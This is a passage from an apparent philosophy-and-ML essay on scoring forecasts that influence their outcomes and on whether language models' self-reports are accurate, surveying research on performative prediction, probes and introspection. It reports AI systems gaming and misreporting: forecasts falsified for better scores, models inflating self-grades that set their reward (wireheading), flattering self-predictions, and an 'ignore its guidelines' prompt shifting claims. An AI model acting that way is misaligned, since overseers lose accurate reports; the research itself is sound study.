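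Resisting exploitation by traders can conflict with minimizing the Brier score of each day's probability. If the price of Sₙ is just below 0.8, the sentence is true and the score is about 0.04. If the price is 0.8 or just above, the sentence is false and the score is about 0.64. A reasoner that aimed only for accuracy would therefore always keep the price just below 0.8. But then a trader could repeatedly buy a share for less than $0.80, wait for the theorem prover to confirm the sentence, and collect $1. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price below 0.8 forever, and it gets the much worse score on infinitely many days. With a threshold of 0.5, as in (∗), there is no such conflict, because the score is about 0.25 on either side.

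The standard also applies only to the long run. Changing a reasoner's probabilities on a single day can't give a trader unlimited profits, so the reasoner could have any probabilities that day and still be a logical inductor. We can therefore use the standard to judge Annie's whole sequence of beliefs, but not to decide what she should believe this afternoon.

### Deferring to rational credence

Paradoxes also arise for people who defer to an expert. Suppose Annie's credence in any claim is at least 0.5 given that the expert's is at least 0.5, and below 0.5 given that the expert's is below 0.5. Campbell-Moore's thesis applies this to a sentence equivalent to "the expert's credence in this sentence is below 0.5". Given that the sentence is true, Annie's credence in it should be 1, but the expert's is below 0.5, so deference requires hers to be below 0.5 too. If she starts with a credence of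 0 in the sentence, a similar argument uses its negation. The expert could be another person, the objective chances or Annie herself.

Schechter, in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, derives a contradiction from a much weaker kind of deference. He considers the principle that the rational credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" is 0. This is hard to deny, because it seems irrational to give any credence to a claim combined with the admission that it deserves none. Now let L be a sentence equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". The argument is short:

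- By the principle, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0.
- The second half of that sentence is equivalent to L, so the whole sentence is too. The rational credence in L is therefore 0.
- L is equivalent to exactly this claim, so we have proved L.
- The rational credence in something we have proved isn't 0, which is a contradiction.

Caie's argument from introspection assumes that a person can perfectly distinguish her credences above 0.5 from those below it. Schechter's argument requires neither this ability nor the law of excluded middle, so giving up that law is not enough to avoid it.

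One could reject the principle, but Schechter thinks that would mean giving up the search for any acceptable principle of this kind. One could accept the contradiction and use a logic that tolerates it, but he gives a related argument for the conclusion that it is rational to be certain of every claim. One could also say that L has no rational credence. This fits well with Kripke's approach to truth, but it means that some apparently meaningful sentences have no rational credence.

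Accuracy doesn't settle the matter. Suppose Annie is ideally rational, so her credence in L is the rational one. If it is 0, L is true and her Brier score on it is 1, the worst possible. If it is some positive number x, L is false and her score is x², so x/2 would have been more accurate. Every positive credence has a more accurate alternative, and 0 is less accurate than nearly all positive credences, so there is no best credence for the consequentialist rule to require. A rule against having any credence with a more accurate alternative would forbid every credence. With Pettigrew's proviso that the better alternative must not itself have a better one, the rule would permit every credence, including 0.

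## Scoring forecasts that change what they forecast

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was hopeless, because an authoritative forecast changes the behaviour it describes. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, three scholars later replied that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast will equal the outcome it causes. Alice had a fixed point with her gradual boss for the same reason. Machine learning researchers now call forecasts that influence their own targets performative predictions. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), researchers in the field look for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about.

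Even if a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may have no incentive to report it.

### A false forecast with a better score

Suppose that when a forecaster announces a probability x for some event, the event's probability becomes 0.2 + 0.4x. Only a forecast of 1/3 is still correct once she has announced it. Her expected Brier score is:

E(x) = (0.2 + 0.4x)(1 − x)² + (0.8 − 0.4x)x² = 0.2 + 0.2x²

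This is lowest at x = 0, so she does best by announcing that the event is impossible, although it then has a probability of 0.2. The table splits her score into the squared gap between her forecast and the resulting probability and a part that depends only on how unpredictable the event has become.

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
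| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.006 | 0.202 | 0.208 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The score penalizes small lies especially lightly. If she lowers her forecast from 1/3 by 0.01, the squared gap rises by 0.00004, while the unpredictability falls by about 0.00135. Other strictly proper scores have the same problem. With the logarithmic score, her best forecast is about 0.18, which makes the event's probability about 0.27.

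In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study this problem in general. They are interested in AI systems that only make predictions, which some researchers have proposed as a safer design than systems that pursue goals. They model the forecaster's influence as a function f, where f(p) is what she believes the probabilities will be if she announces p. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score once we count its influence. A forecast p is a fixed point, and so honest, if f(p) = p.

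Suppose f maps each forecast to the outcome probabilities that result from making it. A forecast is honest if it is a fixed point of f, meaning it matches the probabilities it produces. One can prove that for every strictly proper score, there is an f with a single fixed point for which some other forecast scores better. This conflict is typical. If a smooth f is drawn at random, then under mild conditions, with probability 1, no forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is both optimal and honest.

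One of their examples is a newspaper's forecast of a bank run. The more likely the forecast makes a run seem, the more readers withdraw their money:

f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9)

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. By the Brier score, 0.1 and 0.9 tie for the best honest forecast, with expected scores of 0.09. But announcing that a run is certain does better than either, with an expected score of 0.054, because it makes the probability of a run 0.946.

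### Designing a better score

The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. Let L be the most that the resulting probability can change per unit of change in the forecast. In the first example, L is 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when an event has two possible outcomes, the best forecast under the Brier score differs from the resulting probability by at most L times the forecast's distance from 0.5. The forecast of 0 in the first example reaches this limit, which is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

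If there are only two outcomes and we know a limit on L, we can make the error as small as we like by choosing a different strictly proper score. Their proof uses exponential scores. One version, where higher is better and K is a number we choose, pays the following:

If the event happens: e^(Kx)(1 − x + 1/K)

If it doesn't: e^(Kx)(1/K − x)

In the first example, the forecaster's best report is then 1/3 + 2/(3K). If K is 40, she reports 0.35 and the resulting probability is 0.34.

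The drawback is that the penalties for misreporting become very uneven. With K = 40, a misreport of a given size lowers the expected score nearly 800 times as much when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this guarantee has a similar problem, which grows exponentially as we demand smaller errors. They note that an AI model trained on such a score might predict much less well where the penalties are small. The score also still gives higher scores to some fixed points than to others, so the newspaper would score higher for an approximately honest forecast near 0.9 than for one near 0.1.

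With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every f within a given limit on influence. Under any proper score, there are lines of forecasts that would all receive the same expected score if they were honest. We can then construct an f where moving the report along one of these lines shifts the real probabilities towards ones that score better, and the gain outweighs the penalty for misreporting. The errors this proof guarantees are small, about 0.013L when L is small.

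Errors under the Brier score can be much larger. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear functions f for forecasts over five outcomes, and found the best forecast for 948 of them. On average, the Euclidean distance from the best forecast was 0.100 to the probabilities it produced and 0.152 to the fixed point. By the same measure, the forecast of 0 in the first example is 0.283 from the resulting probabilities. The simulations suggest that sizeable errors are common when forecasts have substantial influence, but because they use random functions, they don't show how much influence real forecasts have.

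### Methods that lead to fixed points

We can also keep the score and change what the forecaster optimises. A forecast is performatively stable if, holding fixed the probabilities it produces, no other forecast would score better against them. This is the non-consequentialist comparison. With a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

A forecaster can look for a stable forecast by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the probability it produces. In the first example, starting from 0 gives 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and so on towards 1/3. This always works when L is below 1, but it fails for Alice with her gradual boss, where L is exactly 1 and her credence swings back and forth. In the bank example, the process leads to 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and to 0.9 if it starts above. The result depends on the starting point, but at least the forecaster isn't choosing a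 fixed point based on its score.

The same distinction matters when training a machine-learning model. If each update treats the observed outcome as given, the updates on average raise a forecast of 0 and leave a forecast of 1/3 unchanged. If the updates also count the forecast's effect on the outcome, as policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning do, they push the forecast down to 0. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that the incentive to choose forecasts for their effect on the outcome can return unnoticed, for example if developers try several training methods and keep the one with the best total score.

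Another approach is to measure regret, which compares the forecaster with a rival scored on the same outcomes. Someone who always forecasts 0 scores 0.20 on average, while a rival who forecast 0.2 for those outcomes would score 0.16. Her average regret is 0.04, and she can remove it only by becoming accurate. Prediction markets also weaken the incentive to manipulate, by giving each trader little influence. A trader whose opinion made up 1% of the market forecast in the first example would misreport by at most 0.002.

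### Audits

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds a penalty for misreporting. In Chan's drift model, an event has an initial probability, which the forecast pulls part of the way towards itself. The first example is a case of this model, with an initial probability of 1/3 and a pull of 40%.

Suppose an audit imposes an expected penalty of k(x − 1/3)² in addition to the Brier score. The forecaster's best report is then:

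x = k / (3k + 0.6)

This is 0 without audits, 0.28 if k = 1 and 0.33 if k = 10, but it never reaches 1/3. Chan proves that no strictly proper score makes honesty optimal in this model, however large the penalty, except when the initial probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. The solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed fee and rely on the audit alone. She then can't earn more by making the event predictable, so she reports 1/3.

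This solution assumes that the auditor can recognise a misreport, which requires some knowledge of the true probability. Chan also doubts that we could impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

Chan's standard of honesty also differs from Oesterheld and colleagues', because it requires the forecaster to report the initial probability. The two standards agree in the drift model but not in Chan's other model, where confident forecasts make an event less predictable. If a candidate has a 90% chance of winning and the forecaster says so, some supporters stay at home and the chance falls to 64%. A forecast of about 78% would have been correct once announced, but the audit would penalise it.

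### Conditional forecasts

When there is no fixed point, we can ask for a conditional forecast instead. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example in which an event has a probability of 0.8 if policymakers do nothing and 0.25 if they intervene. They intervene if the forecast is above 0.5. A forecast above 0.5 therefore makes the probability 0.25, and any other forecast makes it 0.8, so no single number is correct. But the forecast "0.8 without an intervention and 0.25 with one" is correct whatever the policymakers do.

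In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) consider what is guaranteed when we know only which variables can influence which. They prove that a correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast affects the event solely through the condition, here the intervention. They admit that this requirement may be hard to justify in practice. For instance, an epidemic forecast might frighten people into staying at home whether or not the government intervenes.

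Proper scores can still reward false conditional forecasts. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5 under action A and 0.25 under action B, and a decision-maker who wants the event to happen takes the action with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.25, because the decision-maker chooses A. If she instead forecasts 0.2 under A and 0.25 under B, the decision-maker chooses B, so her false forecast for A is never tested and her accurate forecast for B improves her expected score to 0.1875.

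With other decision procedures, even the forecast that gets tested can be false. In Boeken's example, correct forecasts lead to the less predictable action, and the forecaster does better by reporting 0.4 for both actions, which leads to B and scores 0.21.

Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to reward the forecaster according to how well things go for the decision-maker, plus a small bonus from a proper score. If the decision-maker gets 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise, A is worth 0.25 more than B on average. A bonus of at most 0.2 is then too small for the forecaster to gain by steering the choice towards B, but it still rewards accuracy about A. Setting the bonus requires knowing what the decision-maker values and roughly how much the actions differ in value. Even with a suitable bonus, the forecaster gains nothing by being accurate about B.

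The other solution is to remove the unpredictability from the score and keep only the squared gap. In the first example, the expected score becomes (0.6x − 0.2)², which is 0 only at 1/3. We can't observe the gap directly, but we can estimate it from n outcomes that occur under the same forecast, where m is the proportion of them in which the event happens:

Estimated gap = (m − x)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

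This estimate is right on average even with two outcomes. For a forecast of 0, it averages 0.04, the correct value. We don't need to know how the forecast influences events, but a correct forecast has to exist. We also need at least two comparable outcomes, so the method can't be used for one-off events such as a particular election.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) uses competition instead. Each forecaster's payment is her own score minus the average score of her rivals, so making the event more predictable helps them as much as it helps her. The decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster claims that A would give 0.2 and her rival honestly says 0.5, the decision-maker still chooses A, and the liar does worse than her rival by 0.09. The main results assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

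An accurate forecast can still be a bad one to publish, as with the forecast of 0.9 for the bank run. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) argues that accurate social predictions are always achievable but often undesirable.

### Forecasting one's own success

A forecaster may also influence an event by acting. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer. If the reward depended only on the Brier score of the stated confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with confidence 0. The method therefore gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score.

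If an answer has probability c of being correct, the best confidence to report is c, and the expected reward is c − c(1 − c) = c². An answer that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberate mistake earns 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this ranking depends on the Brier score having a maximum penalty. With a logarithmic penalty, the 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average, so the deliberate mistake would be better.

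### Reports and beliefs

The algebra is the same for beliefs. If x is a person's credence in an event and the event's chance is t(x) = 0.2 + 0.4x, then under the consequentialist rule, she should be certain that the event won't happen, even though she can work out that it would then have a 20% chance.

But the forecaster who announces 0 can still believe 0.2, which matches the probability, so only her report is false. The believer has no second, more accurate credence behind the one being scored. So a score that rewards a false report doesn't show that anyone should hold a false belief. It does give us a reason to change how we pay forecasters, which we can do without deciding what makes a belief good.

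This freedom also limits how useful the solutions are to accuracy-first epistemology. An exponential score or a fixed fee with audits might produce honest reports, but neither plausibly explains why accurate beliefs are valuable. The squared gap is a more natural candidate, but it measures distance from chance, so it permits every credence in Handstand.

Conditional forecasts apply only partly to Alice's case. She knows how a boss with a threshold will respond to any credence she has. A forecaster could publish only that conditional information, but Alice still needs a credence in her promotion unless she suspends judgement.

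It can also be unclear whether a forecaster has beliefs separate from her reports. Oesterheld and colleagues call an AI model's forecast honest if it reflects the model's beliefs, and they explicitly assume that the model has such beliefs. Without that assumption, we could still call a forecast of 0 inaccurate, but we couldn't say that the model had lied.

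## How a model's self-report can be accurate but uninformative

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. If we ask a model how sure it is of an answer, it generates its reply in the same way, and we have to decide what to compare the reply with.

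Suppose a model reports that it is 75% sure Canberra is the capital of Australia. We could ask it whether this claim is true or false and see what probability it gives the token "True". We could look at its behaviour, such as how often it gives the same answer or how often answers like this one are right. Or we could search its internal activity for a pattern that marks the claim as true.

The probability a model gives to the token "True" depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. If "True" has a probability of 0.75 and "False" 0.25 at a temperature of 1, the probability of "True" becomes 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.63 at a temperature of 2. The user can change this setting without changing anything the model has learned. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, suggest avoiding this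 distortion by using the temperature from training, usually 1, and not excluding unlikely tokens. Even then, they say, it is unclear how to get from the probability of a token to a credence in a proposition.

When a model's self-report is compared with its behaviour, the result can depend on who rates the behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of text they wrote. On a trait called responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Yet the two groups of raters agreed fairly well with each other, at 0.59.

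### Whether any of these is a belief

We can encourage a person to reveal her credences by paying her according to a strictly proper score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not want it. They propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, and they set four requirements for calling it belief-like:

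- Accuracy: it is mostly right about subjects on which the model should know the truth.
- Coherence: it roughly obeys logic and probability, and treats different wordings of a claim alike.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

A representation can meet each requirement to different degrees, and none of them is enough alone. Researchers often look for representations with a probe, a small separate program used to predict something, such as whether a sentence is true, from the model's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein tested some probes that had been over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is too easy to satisfy, because other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, can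 be about as coherent as truth. We can test whether the model uses a representation by altering it so that it marks a true claim as false, then checking whether the model's answers get worse.

The probability a model gives to "True" may be accurate and fairly coherent, but it is part of the output that a belief is supposed to help produce. How often a model behaves a certain way across many conversations is not a representation. The remaining candidates for beliefs are internal representations, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have any that meet their requirements. They think that if models have none, it isn't very useful to say that models have beliefs.

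Some of the earlier results are only arithmetic, so they apply to self-reports even if models have no beliefs. If the probability of an event depends on the number a model outputs, the consequentialist formula gives that number's expected score. Training that rewards the score can then favour a false report, as it does for a human forecaster. We can also construct an exact counterpart of (∗), with the same best possible score, by asking a model for the probability that the number it is about to output is below 0.5. If a test includes many questions like "Are you a language model?", these easy self-descriptions can dilute the average, as they did for Annie.

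The results about what an agent ought to believe apply to a model's self-report only by analogy. A model whose report disagrees with a probe resembles Annie when she is wrong about her own credence. But coherence and transparency are requirements on credences, so the model has violated them only if the probe measures something belief-like.

### Calibration without discrimination

A model's reported confidence can also be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose three models each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly. The first always reports a confidence of 0.7. The other two split the questions into halves and get 90% right in one half and 50% in the other. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

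| Reported confidence | Calibrated? | Average Brier score | Right answer ranked above wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 on every question | yes | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on the easier half, 0.5 on the other | yes | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 on the easier half, 0.2 on the other | no | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The first model reports its overall success rate, 0.7, for every answer, so its reports contain no information beyond that rate. The second model's Brier score is better by 0.04, the variance of its reports. More generally, if two calibrated models have the same success rate, the one whose reports vary more has the better Brier score.

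The third model has the worst score but separates right answers from wrong ones as well as the second does. Once we had seen its record, we could read 0.6 as 0.9 and 0.2 as 0.5. We couldn't improve the first model's reports this way, because they are all the same.

Discrimination doesn't show that a model has special knowledge of itself either. If the easier half consisted of simple arithmetic, an outsider could sort the questions just as well. A model might also learn to be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, a possibility that Keeling and Street credit to Stephanie Lin and colleagues.

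Constant reports score especially well when the behaviour is rare. If a model lies in 2% of conversations, a report that it never lies has an expected Brier score of 0.02, but it doesn't help anyone find the conversations in which it lies.

### Reports that shape the text they predict

A model's report usually remains in the text it reads when it later acts. The model may then act consistently with the report only because the report is there, much as a forecast can bring about what it forecasts. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty about confidence, implicit bias and sycophancy, here meaning the tendency to give in to social pressure. Each model filled in a questionnaire about a specific task and then did the task, in either the same conversation or a new one, without being told to be consistent.

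When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.40 across the three tasks other than implicit bias, which is within the range that studies find in people. For sycophancy the correlation was 0.47, but it fell sharply when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The models' sycophantic behaviour itself didn't carry over from one conversation to another.

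For implicit bias, where behaviour was almost the same in every conversation, self-reports and behaviour were still linked when measured in separate conversations. In the same-conversation tests, however, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it. A consistent link can therefore help us predict behaviour even when the report is literally false.

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's self-report might match its behaviour. Something stable in the model may produce both, or the report may influence the behaviour that follows in the same conversation. Testing the behaviour in a new conversation, without the report, helps to separate these explanations.

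Suppose, for example, that a model gives in to pressure in 40% of new conversations. If it first reports a probability x that it will give in, its chance of giving in during that same conversation is 0.3 + 0.5x. The expected Brier score of the report is then 0.3 − 0.1x.

| Report | Score in the same conversation | Score in new conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

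If we tested the model only in the same conversation, we would prefer a report of 1, which is the worst possible description of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Questions that disturb the state

Asking about an internal state can also change it. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, without assuming that models feel anything. They used eight models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters and generated 100 ten-turn conversations for each. After every turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, for example of how happy it was, and then removed the question and answer to keep them from affecting the rest of the conversation.

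They also trained a probe for each state. To find the one for wellbeing, they told a model to act happy or sad while answering neutral questions, and looked for the direction in its internal activity that best separated the two sets of answers. To test the probes, they pushed the activity one way or the other along each probe's direction while the model wrote new responses. For every model and state, a separate judge model did better than chance at picking the response that expressed more of the intended state.

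The main comparison was between two probe readings, one taken over the model's last response before the question and the other at the start of its answer. Among the combinations of model and state where ratings rose significantly with the probe reading, the earlier reading explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, and the later one explained 13.6%. The ratings therefore matched the state after the question much better than the state the question was meant to measure.

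Martorell and Bianchi measured how much the rating question changed the probe's reading by comparing the reading after the question with one from the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, where the user had carried on talking. The two readings differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Their median correlation was 0.12, compared with 0.50 for readings at the start of consecutive ordinary replies.

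A question about the length of the model's last response shifted the probe readings as much as questions about feelings did. All the questions required a single number in a similar format, so the switch from conversation to a short numerical answer may explain much of the change.

The ratings still depended partly on the activity that the probes measured. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed that activity along a probe's direction, the rating for that probe's state moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But in 23 of the 32, the rating was more strongly associated with another state's probe than with its own.

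If we scored these ratings against the later probe reading, they would look more accurate, but the question had helped to produce the state they described. The comparison may also overstate their accuracy. The later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to output.

The probes could also be measuring the emotion expressed in the conversation instead of a separate internal state. Martorell and Bianchi reply that a rating is a poor measure if it doesn't even match the tone of the model's last response. Larger models did no better at matching the earlier reading, though none of the eight models was near the size of the leading systems.

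### Reports that repeat text about models

Models learn from text that describes language models, and they may repeat it when asked about themselves. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched the training text of two families of small models for the phrase "as an AI language model". It never appears in the Pile, the roughly 383 billion tokens of text used to train one family. It appears roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in the much smaller set of example dialogues that helped turn a model from the other family into an assistant.

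This assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When asked for one word without hedging, it denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times. If the model isn't conscious, all its denials are correct, but Šekrst found no sign that they depend on whether it is conscious. She therefore gives the denials no more weight as evidence than the claims. Her own experiments used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters, so they don't settle how larger assistants produce such statements.

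Reports about behaviour can be generic too. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured 12 models on nine tests of behaviours such as lying under pressure and giving up correct answers when challenged. They also asked each model to predict how often it would do these things in different situations. The table gives the average correlation between several kinds of prediction and a model's measured behaviour.

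| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own prediction, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own prediction, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for capable AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |

The models predicted better when they had more information, but asking about "you" did not make their predictions more accurate than asking about AI agents in general. It mainly made the answers more flattering. When the models had only a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 0.15 lower for "you" than for AI agents in general. Some models gave the same denial for every situation, so their answers can't be used to identify where problems are more likely.

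As a small exception, predictions from the exact questions contained some information that the average behaviour of the other models did not. Blandfort and Pawar note that this could come from reading the questions well, so it doesn't establish self-knowledge. They also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. This improved some of the models' predictions but changed their behaviour, so a prediction could be accurate about the model before training but not after. To avoid this, a model would need to learn a description that still fits after it has learned it, which is another fixed point.

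Training a model on text about AI can also make that text true of the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in models with 6.9 billion parameters, adding training text about AI systems behaving badly raised the rate of misaligned answers on one set of questions from 45% to 51%, while adding text about them behaving well lowered it to 9%. A model that repeats such text about itself may be right because the text shaped both its behaviour and its report. But someone who had read the text could have predicted that behaviour without asking the model.

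### Self-grades that determine the reward

Many training methods have models evaluate their own work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) studies what happens when a model's grade for its own answer also sets its reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of success instead of doing the task.

In their theoretical argument, a perfect self-grade always earns a reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Each round of honest grading therefore earns at least 1 − r less than claiming a perfect grade. Later rounds can't make up the difference, because no round can earn more than 1.

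They then trained two models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, under three arrangements. In the first, the models did not grade themselves, and an external measure of quality set the reward. In the second, they graded themselves, but the external measure still set the reward. In the third, the self-grade was the reward. When summarising news articles in one sentence, the larger model's reward rose to about 0.95 under the third arrangement, while the quality of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. With only external grading, quality was about 0.20.

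Self-grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The link to reward explains about 0.37 of the gap. The rest may not all be overconfidence, because the external measure counts words shared with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly. The same measure was used in both cases, so it doesn't explain the 0.37 difference. The gap was much smaller, about 0.20, when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive.

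If a model gives all its answers a perfect grade, its grades are inaccurate as well as uninformative. But rewarding the model only for accurate grades would favour deliberately bad answers, as it did when models stated their confidence.

### Believing against one's own assessment

A developer might instead reward a model when its assessments of its conclusions match its decisions about which ones to keep. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that this can destroy useful information. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief.

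Agolli gives an example with 1,000 conclusions, 100 from sound reasoning and 900 from faulty reasoning. In every case, a critic has warned the agent that its reasoning was faulty. The agent uses an internal signal to decide which conclusions to keep. This signal is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the faulty ones. Its self-assessment can't use this signal and relies on other evidence, such as an imperfect check of the reasoning.

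| | Kept and approved | Kept but rejected | Given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound reasoning | 38 | 57 | 5 |
| Faulty reasoning | 1 | 44 | 855 |

The agent is akratic about the 101 conclusions that it keeps but rejects in its self-assessment. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but wrong about 57 of these 101. If the agent had to give up every conclusion it rejected in its self-assessment, it would lose more sound conclusions than faulty ones.

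Suppose we instead made the self-assessment approve every conclusion the agent keeps and reject every one it gives up. Its number of correct verdicts would rise from 920 to 950, but we would learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn by seeing which conclusions the agent kept. The original self-assessment is less accurate but more useful, because it shows which of the kept conclusions to check. Among the kept conclusions, 44 of the 101 it rejects are faulty, compared with 1 of the 39 it approves.

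The numbers are invented, and Agolli accepts that nobody has shown that any current system has this structure. Agolli describes an experiment by Orgad and colleagues that gives evidence for part of it. For one model and one set of questions, a probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one with a probability of 0.85, compared with 0.74 when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true. This suggests that models can contain information about their mistakes that their reports don't fully reflect. But the experiment concerned only whether answers were right, and a right answer can come from faulty reasoning.

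It may also be a mistake to call such a system akratic. A model that asserts a conclusion in reply to one prompt and disowns it in reply to another may have no belief either way. Agolli would say that an agent has both beliefs only if the conclusion guides its further reasoning and actions, and the negative assessment guides how it reports and checks its work. The objection to forcing agreement doesn't depend on whether the model has these beliefs, because disagreement between two processes can be informative even if neither is a belief.

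## Experiments that check self-reports against a known state

A language model can describe itself correctly by repeating text about AI, or by acting in line with what it has just said. To test whether it has any further information about itself, researchers need a question whose answer they can check but the model can't reach in either of these ways. Some ask the model to predict its own behaviour and compare its predictions with an outsider's. Others alter its internal activity and see whether its reports change.

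### Self-prediction against an outsider

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same kind of behavioural records. In a typical question, the model had to predict whether its answer would be odd or even if it were prompted for the next number after 1, 4 and 6. In others, it had to predict the second character of its answer or whether it would choose the more profitable option. It had to reply without writing out any reasoning, so it couldn't produce the answer first and then read it. Binder and colleagues collected its actual answers in separate conversations so that the predictions couldn't influence them.

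Models did badly at predicting their own behaviour without training for it. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained models on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, and gave other models the same amount of training on the behaviour of the model they had to predict. They tested all the models on new kinds of prompt.

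| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the difference. More data didn't close the gap. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

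Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to describe itself can change its behaviour and make the description out of date. Binder and colleagues allowed for this by training the outsider, a second model that predicts the target, on the target's behaviour after the target's own training. They also trained GPT-4o again to change its behaviour, using 1,000 answers from a different model and no prediction questions. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

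Binder and colleagues suggest that a model starts to compute its answer internally and then works out a property of it, such as its second character. That would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found an advantage without any such training. Their tasks included predicting a particular word, up to the tenth, of the model's own reply and working out which of several similar questions had produced a given reply. Models did better on their own behaviour than other models did on average (p = 0.021, so a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage). But that average includes models that are very different from the one they are predicting.

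### A control for similarity

A model predicts similar models better than dissimilar ones, so it might predict itself best because it is most similar to itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to separate this effect from special access.

They used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some were near-twins, versions of the same model trained from different random starting points. The internal state in question was how probable a model found a piece of text, which researchers can calculate directly. For a grammatical sentence S₁ and an ungrammatical one S₂ that differed in a single feature, the model's direct preference was:

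log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

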